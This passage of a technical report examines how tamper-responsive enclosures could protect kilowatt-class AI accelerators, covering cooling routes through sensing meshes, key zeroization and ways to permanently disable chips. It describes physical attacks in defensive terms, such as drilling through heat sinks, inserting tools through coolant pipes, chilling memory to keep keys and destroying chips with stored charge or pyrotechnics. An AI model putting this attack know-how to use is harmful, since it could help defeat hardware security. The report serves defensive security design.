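The layer has to fit into a joint that Nvidia has already improved. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin uses liquid metal between the package's lid and the cold plate, with gold plating on both surfaces to prevent corrosion. A plastic mesh in that joint would undo the benefit of the liquid metal, and the liquid metal would short-circuit any bare tracks. The lid spreads the heat somewhat. If the heat were spread evenly over 40 cm² of lid, the 5 W/mK layer would add about 12 K at 2,300 watts instead of 29 K.

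Thin ceramic looks more promising than plastic. Alumina, a common insulator in electronics, conducts about 25 W/mK, so 0.1 mm of it directly over the dies would add about 6 K at 2,300 watts, and the joints on either side would add more. But ceramic is brittle and could crack under the pressure of the cold plate or as a large package warps with heat. Silicon conducts heat better still, so a sensing die like the one AMD plans for its Versal TR chips would add only about 6 K even at 0.5 mm thick, provided the bond to the main chip conducted well.

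The monitoring circuit would have to detect cuts in a layer whose temperature may change by tens of degrees with every job. No one appears to have demonstrated a tamper-sensing layer under a kilowatt-class cold plate.

Later chips may leave even less room for a joint that the boundary can pass through. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* expects the Rubin Ultra GPU to reach 3,600 watts and to need new cold plates, or in some cases immersion or cooling embedded in the package. Embedded cooling removes the joint because the coolant flows inside the package.

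### Metal through a hole in the mesh

A designer can also leave a hole in the mesh and fill it with metal. *Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Klum, Fairchild and colleagues, 2015) is a patent for a sensing shield with an opening above the hot chip. The opening is about as large as the chip's surface and is 0 to 5 mm from it. A block on the underside of a heat sink reaches through the opening and contacts the chip through thermal paste, while the fins stay outside the shield.

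The metal adds little thermal resistance. At 2,300 watts, the temperature drop across a 16 cm² copper block is about 4 K if the block is 1 mm thick and about 18 K if it is 5 mm thick. Klum and colleagues fix the shield to the housing and use a pressure switch or a light sensor to detect when it separates from the circuit board. Opening the housing triggers the sensor, which cuts power to the memory that holds the keys.

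The weak point is the block itself, because an attacker could drill through the heat sink into the back of the chip without touching the mesh. The patent's heat sink has fins, and a liquid-cooled version might make that attack harder. Chu and colleagues report that the channels in Rubin's cold plate are spaced 100 micrometres apart, so a drill would have to pass through coolant, and a pressure sensor could detect the leak. However, an attacker could drain the cold plate first, and it is already empty during shipping.

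A tamper mesh over the far side of the cold plate would barely impede cooling, because the coolant carries the heat out sideways before it reaches the mesh. The coolant pipes would then have to cross the boundary.

### Coolant pipes through the wall

When the cold plates are inside the enclosure, heat flows from the chip into the coolant and leaves through the pipes, as it does now. The enclosure doesn't make the chip run hotter unless something in the pipes slows the coolant.

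Rubin trays are much easier to cool inside a closed boundary than those of the previous generation. Chu and colleagues report that liquid removed 85 percent of the heat from GB200 and GB300 trays and air removed the other 15 percent. At that ratio, two processor boards drawing 3 kilowatts each would put about 900 watts into the air, and a closed tray would need vents to release it. Rubin trays have no fans and use liquid to cool every component. Coolant enters through one quick coupling at the left rear, passes through a manifold to all the modules, and leaves through another at the right rear. NVIDIA has also replaced the perforated front panel with a sealed one.

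The flow sets the size of the openings. For a rack that gives off 120 kilowatts and warms its coolant by 10 K, the mass of water needed each second is the power divided by the heat that each kilogram carries away:

120,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kg/s,

or about 170 litres a minute. The table repeats the calculation for Rubin hardware, with the pipe's internal diameter chosen so that the water moves at 2 metres per second, a common design speed. Chu and colleagues put each of a tray's two processor boards at about 4.8 kilowatts, so the table rounds a tray to 10.

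| Enclosed hardware | Heat | Water flow for a 10 K rise | Pipe bore, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 2.3 kW | 3.3 litres/min | 6 mm |
| One Rubin compute tray | 10 kW | 14 litres/min | 12 mm |
| A 120 kW rack | 120 kW | 170 litres/min | 43 mm |
| A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 227 kW | 325 litres/min | 59 mm |

Nvidia's coolant is one quarter propylene glycol and carries slightly less heat than water, so the real flows would be about 5 percent higher. Standard parts may also be too narrow. Supermicro's *Liquid Cooling Components* lists a hose with a bore of 1.25 inches (32 mm). It could carry the 120-kilowatt flow at 3.6 metres per second, but the Vera Rubin flow would have to move at nearly 7 metres per second, so an operator would use wider hoses or several in parallel.

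A good mesh detects a 0.3 mm hole, and the coolant pipes are 20 to 200 times wider than that. An attacker who unplugs a hose could push in a camera, a wire or a drill on a flexible shaft. Quick couplings close when disconnected, but a tool can push the valve open again. The pipe therefore needs sharp bends just inside the wall, so that a tool cannot go straight to the electronics, and a mesh around it, so that a drill leaving the pipe breaks a mesh track.

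Splitting the flow also makes each opening smaller. A Vera Rubin rack would need about 96 tubes of 6 mm in each direction, which would keep out larger tools but create nearly 200 joints.

Hewlett Packard's patent *Liquid cooling tamper detection* describes a sensor in the port where the coolant line enters the enclosure, which detects tampering inside the line. Such a sensor would have to distinguish a probe from bubbles, drifting debris and the surge when a pump starts.

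### Screens in the coolant

Petrie and Aarne suggest a defensive layer that lets the liquid through. The simplest version is a metal screen across the pipe. A screen with 0.3 mm holes would stop cameras and most tools but also obstruct the flow.

Suppose the holes make up 40 percent of the screen's area. At 2 metres per second, a standard formula for perforated plates gives a pressure loss of about 16 kilopascals, which a pump can easily supply. If dirt blocked half the holes, the loss at the same flow would rise to about 100 kilopascals, so in practice the flow would fall and the chips would get hotter. Widening the 120-kilowatt rack's pipe from 43 mm to 68 mm at the screen would reduce the loss to under 3 kilopascals with a clean screen and about 16 with a half-blocked one. For the Vera Rubin rack, the wider section would measure about 93 mm.

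Filters outside the boundary can keep most of the dirt away. In *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft for the Open Compute Project, Yaroch and Miller say that most coolant distribution units may already contain inline filters of about 50 micrometres. These are six times finer than the security screen. For filtering down to 5–25 micrometres, they favour diverting 5 to 15 percent of the flow through a separate filter, because a clog there does not block the rest of the flow.

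New pipework sheds metal particles, and Yaroch and Miller expect frequent filter changes at first. An installer should therefore flush the loop before closing the enclosure. Pressure sensors on both sides of the screen would show blockage, and a sudden drop in flow resistance could mean that someone had cut through it.

The screen could also serve as a tamper-detecting mesh, with insulated wires that a circuit checks for breaks. The draft lists stainless steel and the plastics PTFE and PEEK among the materials that should withstand the coolant. But under the draft, operators should still confirm compatibility at the highest operating temperature, and a slow failure of the insulation would look like an attack.

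### Leaks, stray heat and air pressure inside

A leak inside a closed tray is harder to find than one in an open rack because nobody can see it. The Open Compute Project's *Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention* lists automatic responses, including cutting electrical power, closing solenoid valves and shutting down the coolant distribution unit. An enclosure needs leak sensors at its lowest points and valves outside the wall, where technicians can reach them. A leak alarm should normally stop the machine without erasing its keys.

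Pulling coolant through the system instead of pushing it also limits leaks, because a small hole then draws air in and lets little liquid out. StorageReview's *High Performance Leak Free Liquid Cooling* describes Chilldyne's version, whose tubing is nearly as thin as network cable. Thin tubes need only small openings in the enclosure, but the suction can never exceed one atmosphere, which limits how fast coolant can flow through them. A tube with a 4 mm bore would have to carry one Rubin GPU's coolant at more than 4 metres per second, so a designer would probably need several tubes per chip.

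Some heat escapes into the air even in liquid-cooled machines. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* states that liquid captures more than 98 percent of the heat in eight-GPU Rubin servers. If the same share applied to a 227-kilowatt rack, up to 4.5 kilowatts would escape into the air inside the cabinet. The cabinet's 9 m² of metal walls lose roughly 10 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference between the inside air and the room, so the inside air would settle about 50 K above room temperature. A small radiator and fan inside the cabinet, with the radiator connected to the coolant, would prevent this.

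Pressure also builds up in an airtight box as it heats. Warming the air in a sealed tray from 20 to 60°C raises its pressure by about 14 percent, enough to push on an 80 × 44 cm lid with a force equal to the weight of roughly half a tonne. The lid would bulge and could disturb a mesh or a radio sensor. An IBM patent by Fisher, Long and colleagues describes a vent that equalises the pressure inside and outside a tamper-responsive housing. Such a vent can be narrow and winding because it does not have to carry cooling air.

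### A closed loop inside the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne also propose keeping the coolant inside the enclosure. Pumps circulate it between the cold plates and a liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger at the wall, where metal plates separate it from the building's water. An attacker who enters through a water pipe reaches only the narrow passages between the plates and still has to cut through metal to get into the inner loop.

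The heat has to cross the plates, so the inner coolant must be warmer than the water outside. In Intel's specifications for plate exchangers in immersion cooling, water enters at 33°C and leaves at 38°C, while the inner coolant cools from 43 to 38°C. The inner coolant is therefore 5 K warmer than the water at both ends of the exchanger. The specified water flows correspond to loads of about 15 to 100 kilowatts, and Intel treats anything larger as custom work. With a similar exchanger, the building would have to supply water at 40°C to give a Rubin system coolant at 45°C.

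A rack enclosure may not need to add that 5 K, because liquid-cooled racks already have such an exchanger in the coolant distribution unit, and the designer can draw the boundary around it. Supermicro sells a unit 17.7 cm high that handles up to 250 kilowatts, enough for a Vera Rubin rack. The company offers that rack with the coolant unit either inside the cabinet or elsewhere in the row. The water pipes would be as wide as before, but they would end at the exchanger.

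A tray enclosure would need an additional heat exchanger. With water on both sides and typical performance, transferring 10 kW across a 5 K temperature difference takes about 0.5 m² of plate. The plate can be folded into a compact block, but the block and two pumps would have to fit into a tray that is 4.5 cm high and already full.

The pumps are the main new risk. If they stopped, a 2.3-kilowatt chip would heat an assumed half a kilogram of copper and 50 millilitres of trapped water by nearly 6 K per second, so the control circuit would have only a few seconds to cut the power. Technicians can replace either of the two pumps in Supermicro's coolant unit while it runs, but not through a closed wall. A magnetic coupling might help, since it can turn a pump wheel through a solid barrier and leave the motor outside.

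The inner loop can double as a tamper sensor. If it runs at a higher pressure than the building's water, a hole in the exchanger makes its pressure fall. A circuit would compare the pressure, flow and fluid level with the values expected for the current temperature and pump speed. A very small hole would still be hard to distinguish from a worn seal.

Closed loops already exist at server scale. Iceotope's *KUL AI GIGABYTE G293* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure, 13.5 cm high, around a server with up to eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Up to 27 litres of non-conducting fluid carry as much as 4.3 kilowatts of heat to an outside loop, which supplies 9 litres a minute at no more than 40°C. The system has two pumps for redundancy and monitors their condition, speed and power, as well as fluid level and temperature. Iceotope built it for cooling and does not present it as tamper-responsive. A Rubin tray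 gives off about seven times as much heat per centimetre of height.

Coolant can also run through channels in the enclosure wall. Hot components press against the wall, and no liquid enters the space around them. Eaton's *Liquid cooled enclosures chassis* describes such housings for data centre servers and defence electronics. For single circuit boards, nVent's *How Liquid Flow Through Modules Work Reliably in Rugged Environments* describes a module that removes up to 300 watts, about an eighth of the cooling one Rubin GPU needs, while keeping the liquid away from the board.

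### Air through metal foam

Existing air-cooled HSMs have vents and rely on people to inspect them. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* tells staff to check the front and rear vents for damage and for signs that someone has tried to insert objects. The fan tray and power supplies sit outside the security boundary, so replacing them does not set off a tamper event.

Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors would monitor the exact shape of the foam, so drilling or replacing it would change the signal. Heat would pass from the chip into a finned heat sink, then into the air and out through the foam.

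Air carries too little heat for current racks. Each cubic metre absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per kelvin, so a 227-kilowatt rack with a 15 K rise would need 12.5 cubic metres every second. Even without the foam's resistance, that air would have to move at more than 9 metres per second through the whole front of a cabinet 2.2 m high and 0.6 m wide. Even one 1,200-watt chip would need an opening about 18 cm square with air moving at 2 metres per second. GSI's *Data Center Liquid Cooling* puts the threshold for needing liquid at about 700 watts per processor socket or 30 kilowatts per rack.

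Foam could still suit a guarantee processor, a network switch or an older accelerator. It cannot leak, but it collects dust, which restricts airflow. Halving the airflow doubles the air's temperature rise from 15 to 30 K. The system would have to monitor fan speed, the pressure difference across the foam and the exhaust temperature, as well as the radio signal.

### A boiling fluid that senses intrusion

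The IBM patent by Campbell and colleagues describes an enclosure that also uses its coolant for sensing. The electronics sit in a non-conducting liquid inside a sealed housing. The liquid boils on the hot parts, and the vapour rises, condenses on cooler surfaces near the top and runs back down. In one version the vapour condenses directly on the mesh that lines the housing, and the heat passes through the mesh and the metal wall to the air outside.

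Boiling makes the mesh tolerable by spreading the heat over a larger area. At 1,200 watts, the 0.1 mm plastic layer would add 250 K over 16 cm² but only about 13 K over a 20 × 15 cm lid. At 2,300 watts, it adds about 26 K over the lid. Boiling and condensation require further temperature differences.

The sensing relies on a physical law. When a pure liquid and its vapour share a closed space, each temperature corresponds to one pressure. A detector measures both and calculates

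*r* = *f*(*T*) − *P*,

where *f*(*T*) is the pressure expected at temperature *T* and *P* is the measured pressure. If someone pierces the housing, fluid escapes and air enters, and the measurements no longer match. The detector raises the alarm when *r* exceeds a threshold, and can then erase keys or disable the card. In practice it should react to a large difference in either direction, because air leaking in raises the measured pressure and makes *r* negative.

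This test might miss a small hole for a while. If the pressure inside is higher than outside, vapour leaks out and no air comes in. Some of the remaining liquid boils to replace the lost vapour, and temperature and pressure fall together along the normal curve. Campbell and colleagues add a second test that compares the fluid's temperature with that of the air outside, since escaping fluid cools what is left. This second test works best when the electronics are idle, because a running accelerator would reheat the fluid. A well-equipped attacker might also drill inside a chamber filled with the same vapour at the same pressure.

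Accelerators pose two further problems. On a plain surface, these non-conducting fluids typically remove only about 20 watts per square centimetre before a film of vapour insulates the chip. Rubin gives off more than 140 watts per square centimetre over its two dies, so it would need a large metal spreader or forced flow. The second problem is pressure on the housing. Novec 7000, one of the fluids the patent names, reaches about 2.2 bar at 60°C and would push outwards on a tray lid with a force of more than 4 tonnes.

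Campbell and colleagues describe another version in which two tubes connect the housing to an external condenser, so the heat doesn't have to pass through the mesh. The tubes share the same fluid, so cutting one disturbs the pressure and should set off the alarm. This handles the problem of pipe openings well, but a leak stops the cooling as well as triggering the sensor.

Patent offices do not normally ask for a prototype, so a patent is not evidence of a working product. The cooling part of the idea is at least plausible at this scale. HotHardware's *ASRock's Liquid-Cooled NVIDIA HGX B300 Server Doesn't Use Any Water* describes a server that cools eight-GPU Nvidia hardware with a non-conducting fluid. The sensing part would still need tests with real leaks, changing workloads and years of ageing.

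### Matching the cooling to the enclosure

The temperatures in the table are calculations for a 2,300-watt chip. The last column lists the closest existing hardware, none of which combines kilowatt-class cooling with tamper sensing.

| Design | Added temperature | Cooling openings | Closest working hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic or silicon sensing layer | About 6 K, plus joints | None | None at a kilowatt |
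| Copper block through the mesh | 4–18 K | One chip-sized hole, filled with metal | Ordinary heat sinks |
| Pipes through the wall | Almost none | Two of 12 mm per tray, or 59 mm per rack | Rubin trays |
| Closed inner loop | About 5 K for each added exchanger | Two water pipes that end at metal plates | 4.3 kW sealed server; 250 kW coolant units |
| Air through foam | Depends on airflow | Hundreds of square centimetres per chip | HSMs with ordinary vents |
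| Boiling fluid | At least 26 K through a plastic mesh | None, or two tubes | Servers with non-conducting coolant |

For a single accelerator board, the best near-term choice is a cold plate that forms part of the enclosure wall, with copper touching the chip and a tamper-sensing mesh over the far side of the coolant channels. Heat then reaches the coolant without crossing plastic, and no hoses run through the space that holds the electronics. A sensing layer of ceramic or silicon would be neater, but chip makers would have to design it into the package.

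Running coolant pipes through the enclosure wall suits trays, because Rubin trays already have one inlet, one outlet and no fans. Designers would have to bend and monitor two 12 mm pipes, which seems much easier than fitting another heat exchanger and pumps into the tray.

For a rack, the closed loop is the stronger design. The coolant unit is already part of the system, and putting it inside the boundary means that the two pipes wide enough for tools no longer provide a route to the electronics. Intel's *Delivering a High Performance Compute for Extreme Edge Environments* gives some small-scale support for this approach, describing a liquid-cooled Dell server that runs inside an enclosure sealed against dust and water jets. A developer should next build a dummy rack with heaters in place of the expensive chips, run it at full power, and test whether changes in pumping, flow and temperature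 trigger false tamper alarms.

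## What happens to keys and chips when the enclosure trips

Suppose someone drills through the lid of a sealed, running tray and cuts one track of the mesh beneath it. At that moment the signing keys are still intact, the four GPUs are still computing, and their memory is full of readable data. What the attacker gets depends on how quickly the enclosure can erase the keys, stop the GPUs and clear their memory, and on whether the GPUs can work without what it destroys.

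### The first seconds of a trip

The times below come from HSMs, sensor prototypes and rough calculation, since no tamper-responsive AI tray is publicly available to measure.

1. The monitoring circuit reads the mesh. Thales' resistive monitor needs less than 100 microseconds to detect a cut. A capacitive cover like the one Immler and colleagues built takes 38 milliseconds per full measurement, and the radio prototypes take seconds.
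2. A self-contained tamper circuit compares the reading with its limits and trips. Simple logic does this in under a microsecond, but a circuit that waits for several bad readings in a row multiplies the time of the first step.
3. The circuit erases the keys. Smith, Arnold and Kisley (2021), in *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7*, give a time of 100 nanoseconds for IBM's 4769, a descendant of the 4758.
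4. The circuit cuts the power to the accelerators. A GPU that draws 2,300 amps at 1 volt would empty an assumed 10 millifarads of nearby capacitors in about 4 microseconds. Capacitors on the 54-volt side can keep it running for some milliseconds longer unless the voltage regulators also switch off.
5. The working data in the accelerators' memory fades, which can take several seconds.
6. The next attestation fails because the device no longer has a key to sign it with. Depending on how often the verifier asks, this happens seconds or minutes after the trip.

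An attacker with hand tools needs seconds to get a probe from a hole in the enclosure to a chip, so a reaction within a few milliseconds is fast enough. Explosive cutting tools are much faster, reaching up to 25,000 feet (7.6 km) per second according to Weingart's 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*. At that speed, a tool would cross a tray 4.5 cm high in about 6 microseconds and could destroy the erasing circuit before a sensor that takes 100 microseconds to react had detected it. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out several sensors that can each start the response, so that an attacker can't stop it by hitting one spot.

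The fifth step is the weak one for AI hardware. An HSM protects a few short keys, but a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory that may hold a valuable model's weights. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of the older H100 at about 3 terabytes per second. Even at that rate, overwriting Rubin's memory would take about a tenth of a second, during which the chip needs power. The enclosure would have to delay the fourth step and store up to 230 joules for each GPU in case the attacker had already cut the power. Encrypting the memory would avoid this, because the circuit could then erase one key instead of 288 gigabytes, but encryption would use roughly a tenth of the chip's computing capacity.

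Large chips also need to clear their parts in a set order. AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025) describes this process for the ordinary Versal chips. Customers can choose an interrupt, a reset or a lockdown as the response to tampering, and can also have the chip erase a battery-backed key. In a lockdown, the chip's permanent start-up code can clear only the management section, so it first alerts other firmware to clear the processors, internal network and programmable logic, and then clears the management section last. This order depends on the firmware still running correctly during an attack. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* reports that researchers showed the built-in monitor on one older family of AMD's programmable chips reacted too slowly to clear the memory.

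### Keeping the trigger off the network

Petrie and colleagues want the tamper circuit to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. The guarantee processor has to accept messages from outside to install firmware updates and exchange keys with other guarantee processors. If its software could also trip the enclosure, anyone who stole the update keys or found a flaw in the code could ruin a whole fleet with one message.

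IBM already separates the two kinds of erasure in its newer 4770 module. Under the module's security policy (IBM, 2023), administrators can clear customers' keys by command, but only the tamper hardware can start the erasure that leaves the module inoperable. The application firmware plays no part in that erasure. An AI enclosure could follow the same rule. The guarantee processor could pause an accelerator on outside orders, but only a physical sensor could start an irreversible response.

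The separation makes the circuit harder to maintain, because its limits can't be adjusted over the network and have to be right when the enclosure leaves the factory. If operators could adjust them remotely, an intruder could narrow them until every enclosure tripped. An intruder could still trip a sensor indirectly by hacking the building's cooling controls and changing the coolant temperature. Overheating should therefore only cut the power, and a temperature reading alone should never start permanent disablement.

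### Where the keys sit

HSMs usually store their most important key in battery-backed memory, a small static RAM that keeps its contents when the mains power is off. The 4770 stores its other private keys in flash memory, including the one that proves it is a genuine IBM module, and encrypts them with a single key held in the battery-backed memory. When the enclosure trips, the tamper controller overwrites that key with zeros or random values, which makes everything in the flash unreadable much faster than erasing the flash would.

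The same method scales up to AI models. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators that can receive data in encrypted form, decrypt it only internally, and encrypt it again before it leaves. Terabytes of weights can then be kept on ordinary storage outside the boundary, and erasing a short key inside leaves the chip unable to decrypt any of them.

Chips often keep a built-in identity key in fuses or antifuses, which are microscopic one-time switches that need no battery. An antifuse starts out disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. The only way to erase a key stored in antifuses is therefore to connect the remaining ones, so that every bit reads the same. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that an attacker might first disable the high-voltage source this requires.

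A retrofitted enclosure can wipe its own keys and those of the guarantee processor, but it can't wipe a key fused into the accelerator unless the chip maker has provided a way. An accelerator with such a key might still pass its maker's attestation after the enclosure trips, so a verifier should always ask for the guarantee processor's signature as well.

A PUF key isn't stored while the device is off, but once the device rebuilds it from the enclosure wall, the key passes through wires and registers like any other key. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might read it there with tiny probes or a laser. They suggest placing those wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

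### Traces that survive erasure

Memory can keep a trace of a key after the power is cut or new data overwrites the key. *Tamper Resistance* reports that static RAM colder than about −20°C holds its contents for several seconds without power, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Dynamic RAM, the type used for an accelerator's main memory, holds its contents for several seconds even without cooling. Chilling it gives an attacker more time to move it to another machine and read it.

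Liquid cooling makes this attack easier because the owner controls the coolant that flows past the chips. Very cold coolant could chill the memory through the cold plates without damaging the boundary. Temperature sensors therefore belong at the coolant inlet and beside the memory, and they should trigger erasure of the keys well before the memory gets cold enough to hold its data.

Keys can also leave a lasting imprint in memory. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. At power-on, about 90 percent of the relevant memory bits came up with their old values. With a 56-bit key, a length that banks once used, about six bits would then be wrong, and a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 32 million ways to pick six bits out of 56. A 256-bit key would have about 26 wrong bits, too many for blind guessing, but other values calculated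 from the key may still be in memory and narrow the search. AI enclosures would have to stay closed for years, so their designers need to account for this effect.

Weingart recommends regularly scrambling or inverting anything that stays in memory for long. If the circuit flips every bit of a key once an hour, each memory cell spends equal time at 0 and 1, so neither value is likely to burn in. X-rays can burn in the contents much faster, and the contents then survive both power loss and overwriting. A radiation sensor has to detect the X-rays before that happens.

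A circuit can erase the memory by cutting its power or overwriting it. Weingart considers cutting the power reliable if the circuit also grounds the memory's supply line, which drains the remaining charge, and if sensors guard against cold and radiation. Overwriting also works on chilled memory, but it needs power while someone may be destroying the power supply. A careful design would overwrite the memory first and then ground the supply line.

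Makers also have to test the memory parts they buy. *Tamper Resistance* warns that a chip model that passes a test for leftover data can fail it a year later, because the manufacturer has no reason to keep that property constant. In 2005, Sergei Skorobogatov extracted data from the flash memory of small processors even after it had been erased several times. Weingart regards physical destruction as the only completely reliable way to erase data.

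### A chip without keys still computes

After a trip, IBM's 4769 card can run only diagnostic functions, even if every chip on it is undamaged. According to the installation manual, the card can't operate without its device key, and nothing can restore it, even if the trip was accidental. IBM could do this because it designed the whole card around that key.

An ordinary accelerator doesn't need a key stored in a third-party enclosure to run. If the enclosure's only response is to zeroize its keys, the accelerator loses its identity and its access to encrypted data, but the chip can still compute.

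Erasing the keys may be enough when the owner needs to protect something that exists only in encrypted form. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading AI developer placing its model on hardware controlled by another state. The host could use the model but not copy or change it. If the host opened the enclosure and the keys were erased in time, the host would still have working chips but could not decrypt the model.

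An owner who only wants computing power loses much less. They already have their code and training data, or can copy both before the break-in. They can take out the guarantee processor, fit an ordinary network card, and start a new run. The other party will notice that the signatures have stopped, but the run will continue.

An opened accelerator that has lost its keys still can't join an encrypted group of intact ones. This matters if the owner has opened only a few, since large training runs need thousands of chips working together. But the owner can link opened chips to each other. 223 Vera Rubin racks hold as many GPUs as Meta's Llama 3 run used, and Rubin GPUs are so much faster that far fewer of them would do the same work. Zeroization therefore can't secure a promise about future use unless the trip destroys something the chip needs to run.

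### Firmware that only an intact enclosure can decrypt

Petrie and Aarne examine one way to create such a need. The accelerator's firmware, the low-level code it needs to start, would be stored encrypted, and only a PUF key from the enclosure wall could decrypt it. Damage to the wall would destroy the key, and the accelerator would fail to start the next time someone turned it on. The chip's tuning values could be encrypted in the same way. This method does not damage the chip, and a trusted party could supply the firmware again after a false alarm.

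However, the decrypted firmware is the same for every accelerator of a given type. An attacker who obtains one readable copy can start all of them, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. If 100 people have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the code, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 39 percent. Encrypting the firmware differently for each device doesn't help, because it all decrypts to the same code. Checking the manufacturer's signature doesn't help either, because the leaked code is genuine. This method might slow down a smuggler, but it is too vulnerable to leaks for a treaty that covers a million chips.

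Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid the shared secret. The design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation such as an addition or the routing of data. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it out of the chip.
2. An outside authority signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its usage allowance.
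4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

Each licence works for only one block and one random number, so a leaked copy is useless anywhere else. The main version also stores no secret that an attacker could extract. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

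This would make the response to tampering much simpler. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on, so the tamper circuit would only have to interrupt the power, and the accelerator would stay locked until the authority issued new licences. After a false alarm, the owner would get the chip back undamaged.

But the blocks have to be built into the silicon, so they can't be retrofitted. They also bring back the risk of remote sabotage, because whoever issues the licences can stop the whole fleet by withholding them. If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would never run again. Petrie proposes distributed backups and a rule that several independent parties must approve each licence. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion to spend. Resisting an open attack by a state is a more ambitious goal.

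### Making the chip unable to compute

Disablement removes the need for licences and secret firmware, but the owner can't reverse it. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods.

The first method puts thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the accelerator. The accelerator works only if they are in the right pattern, so a trip connects many of them and leaves the chip permanently inoperable. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but the chip maker has to build it in from the start. If writing each antifuse took 10 microseconds, writing a million one by one would take 10 seconds. Writing 1,000 at once would cut that to 10 milliseconds, but would need a stronger high-voltage supply, which has to sit where an attacker can't disconnect it first.

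The second method uses large capacitors that charge during normal operation. A trip releases their charge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage they can't survive. This needs only simple additional circuits and no change to the main die, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for retrofitting. It is hard to ensure that the damage is complete, because an accelerator's power supply contains many components that smooth out surges, and the chip has many identical cores. A surge that ruined a few of Blackwell's 192 cores might leave the others usable. Capacitors also lose their charge in storage, so an unplugged tray would need a battery to keep them full. Technicians would need a safe way to discharge them before working on the tray.

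The third and most experimental method ignites a heat-producing material on the chip's surface. A kilowatt-class accelerator already has to pass its heat through that surface to a cold plate, so an extra layer could make the chip run hotter. The cold plate would also draw heat away from the chip when the material ignited. The material would create a fire risk in a closed tray and complicate shipping. The military has accepted such risks for small parts. *Tamper Resistance* mentions devices that destroy their memory chips inside steel cans built to contain the effects.

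In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, Mehmet Sencan (2025) argues that physically destroying a chip gives stronger protection than zeroization against opponents who can extract keys with lasers or tamper with chips during shipment. Licensed specialists with government permits tested this kind of destruction on a data centre GPU. Some tests destroyed the chip, while others left it intact.

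The approach does not seem ready for immediate deployment, although the talk presents it that way. According to the talk, Sencan still has to develop certified containment, obtain approval for transport, and connect the mechanism to advanced tamper detection. Operators would also need permits, trained staff and a disposal procedure. The test GPU was an Nvidia P100, a much smaller and older accelerator than Rubin. A rack would contain 72 of these mechanisms, next to technicians and coolant pipes, and an ordinary data centre seems very unlikely to accept that.

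| Response | Integration needed | Retrofit? | Main safety concern | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroization alone | Keys in erasable memory | Yes | None | Yes, with new keys |
| Encrypted firmware | Changes to how the chip starts | Only with the chip maker's help | None | Yes, with new firmware |
| Embedded off-switches | Blocks throughout the chip | No | None physically, but licences can be withheld | Yes, with new licences |
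| Antifuses | Throughout the chip | No | Low | No |
| Stored charge | Extra circuits near the chip | Yes | Electric shock | No |
| Heat-producing material | On the chip's surface | Perhaps | Fire | No |

Future accelerators should use antifuses or off-switches, depending on whether the parties are more afraid of an open breach or of each other's control over licences. For existing accelerators, stored charge is the most practical choice, but only after tests on the exact model have shown that no useful part of the chip survives. With any of these methods, the circuit should erase the keys first, because data in the memory beside a ruined processor can still be readable.

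### What becomes of a tripped chip

HSM makers already have procedures for devices that have tripped. The mildest is a lock that an authorised person can clear. On Luna 7 HSMs, Thales' *Tamper Protection* explains, events such as overheating, card removal or chassis intrusion trigger this kind of lock. By default, only the HSM's security officer can then log in, check its status and clear the lock (*Security in Operation*, Thales). Customers can choose a stricter setting that decommissions the device instead.

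A lock would suit an accelerator that had only overheated. But the security officer works for the HSM's owner, and under a treaty the owner is the party suspected of tampering, so someone the owner doesn't control would have to approve the unlocking. If the mesh has been cut, nobody should clear the lock without an inspection.

After a tamper event, an nShield HSM stops its cryptographic work, alerts the operator, and forces a return to factory settings, according to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*. Administrators then re-provision it, using a set of smart cards to restore the keys from a backup. An AI operator could restore the keys to its own data in the same way. A backup of the signing key, however, would let its holder sign statements without the device, so a re-provisioned accelerator needs a new signing key, and verifiers should reject the old one.

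The owner might also send the device back to its maker. In *Product returns*, Entrust tells customers to reset a working HSM to its factory state first, but it accepts a broken one without a reset. The diagnostics on IBM's tripped cards let engineers investigate the cause without recovering any secrets. A similar investigation could help determine whether an attack or a fault tripped an AI enclosure. If the maker is in a rival country, both sides will want to be present for the investigation.

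The last option is to scrap the hardware. IBM offers no repair for its card, and a tripped one never returns to service. Entrust's *Security Incident and Response* advises customers to destroy an HSM when they can no longer guarantee its integrity. If an IBM card has failed and no longer accepts commands, its owner can either shred it or cut a wire to disconnect the battery, which makes the hardware delete its keys.

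Scrapping an accelerator calls for more supervision than scrapping an HSM. A zeroized GPU still computes, so an owner could report it as scrap and use it elsewhere. Smith and colleagues tell HSM owners to record each card's serial number, location and condition, and to check the inventory at least every quarter. For accelerators under an agreement, inspectors would also have to watch the destruction or take the chips away.

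### Making a silent trip visible

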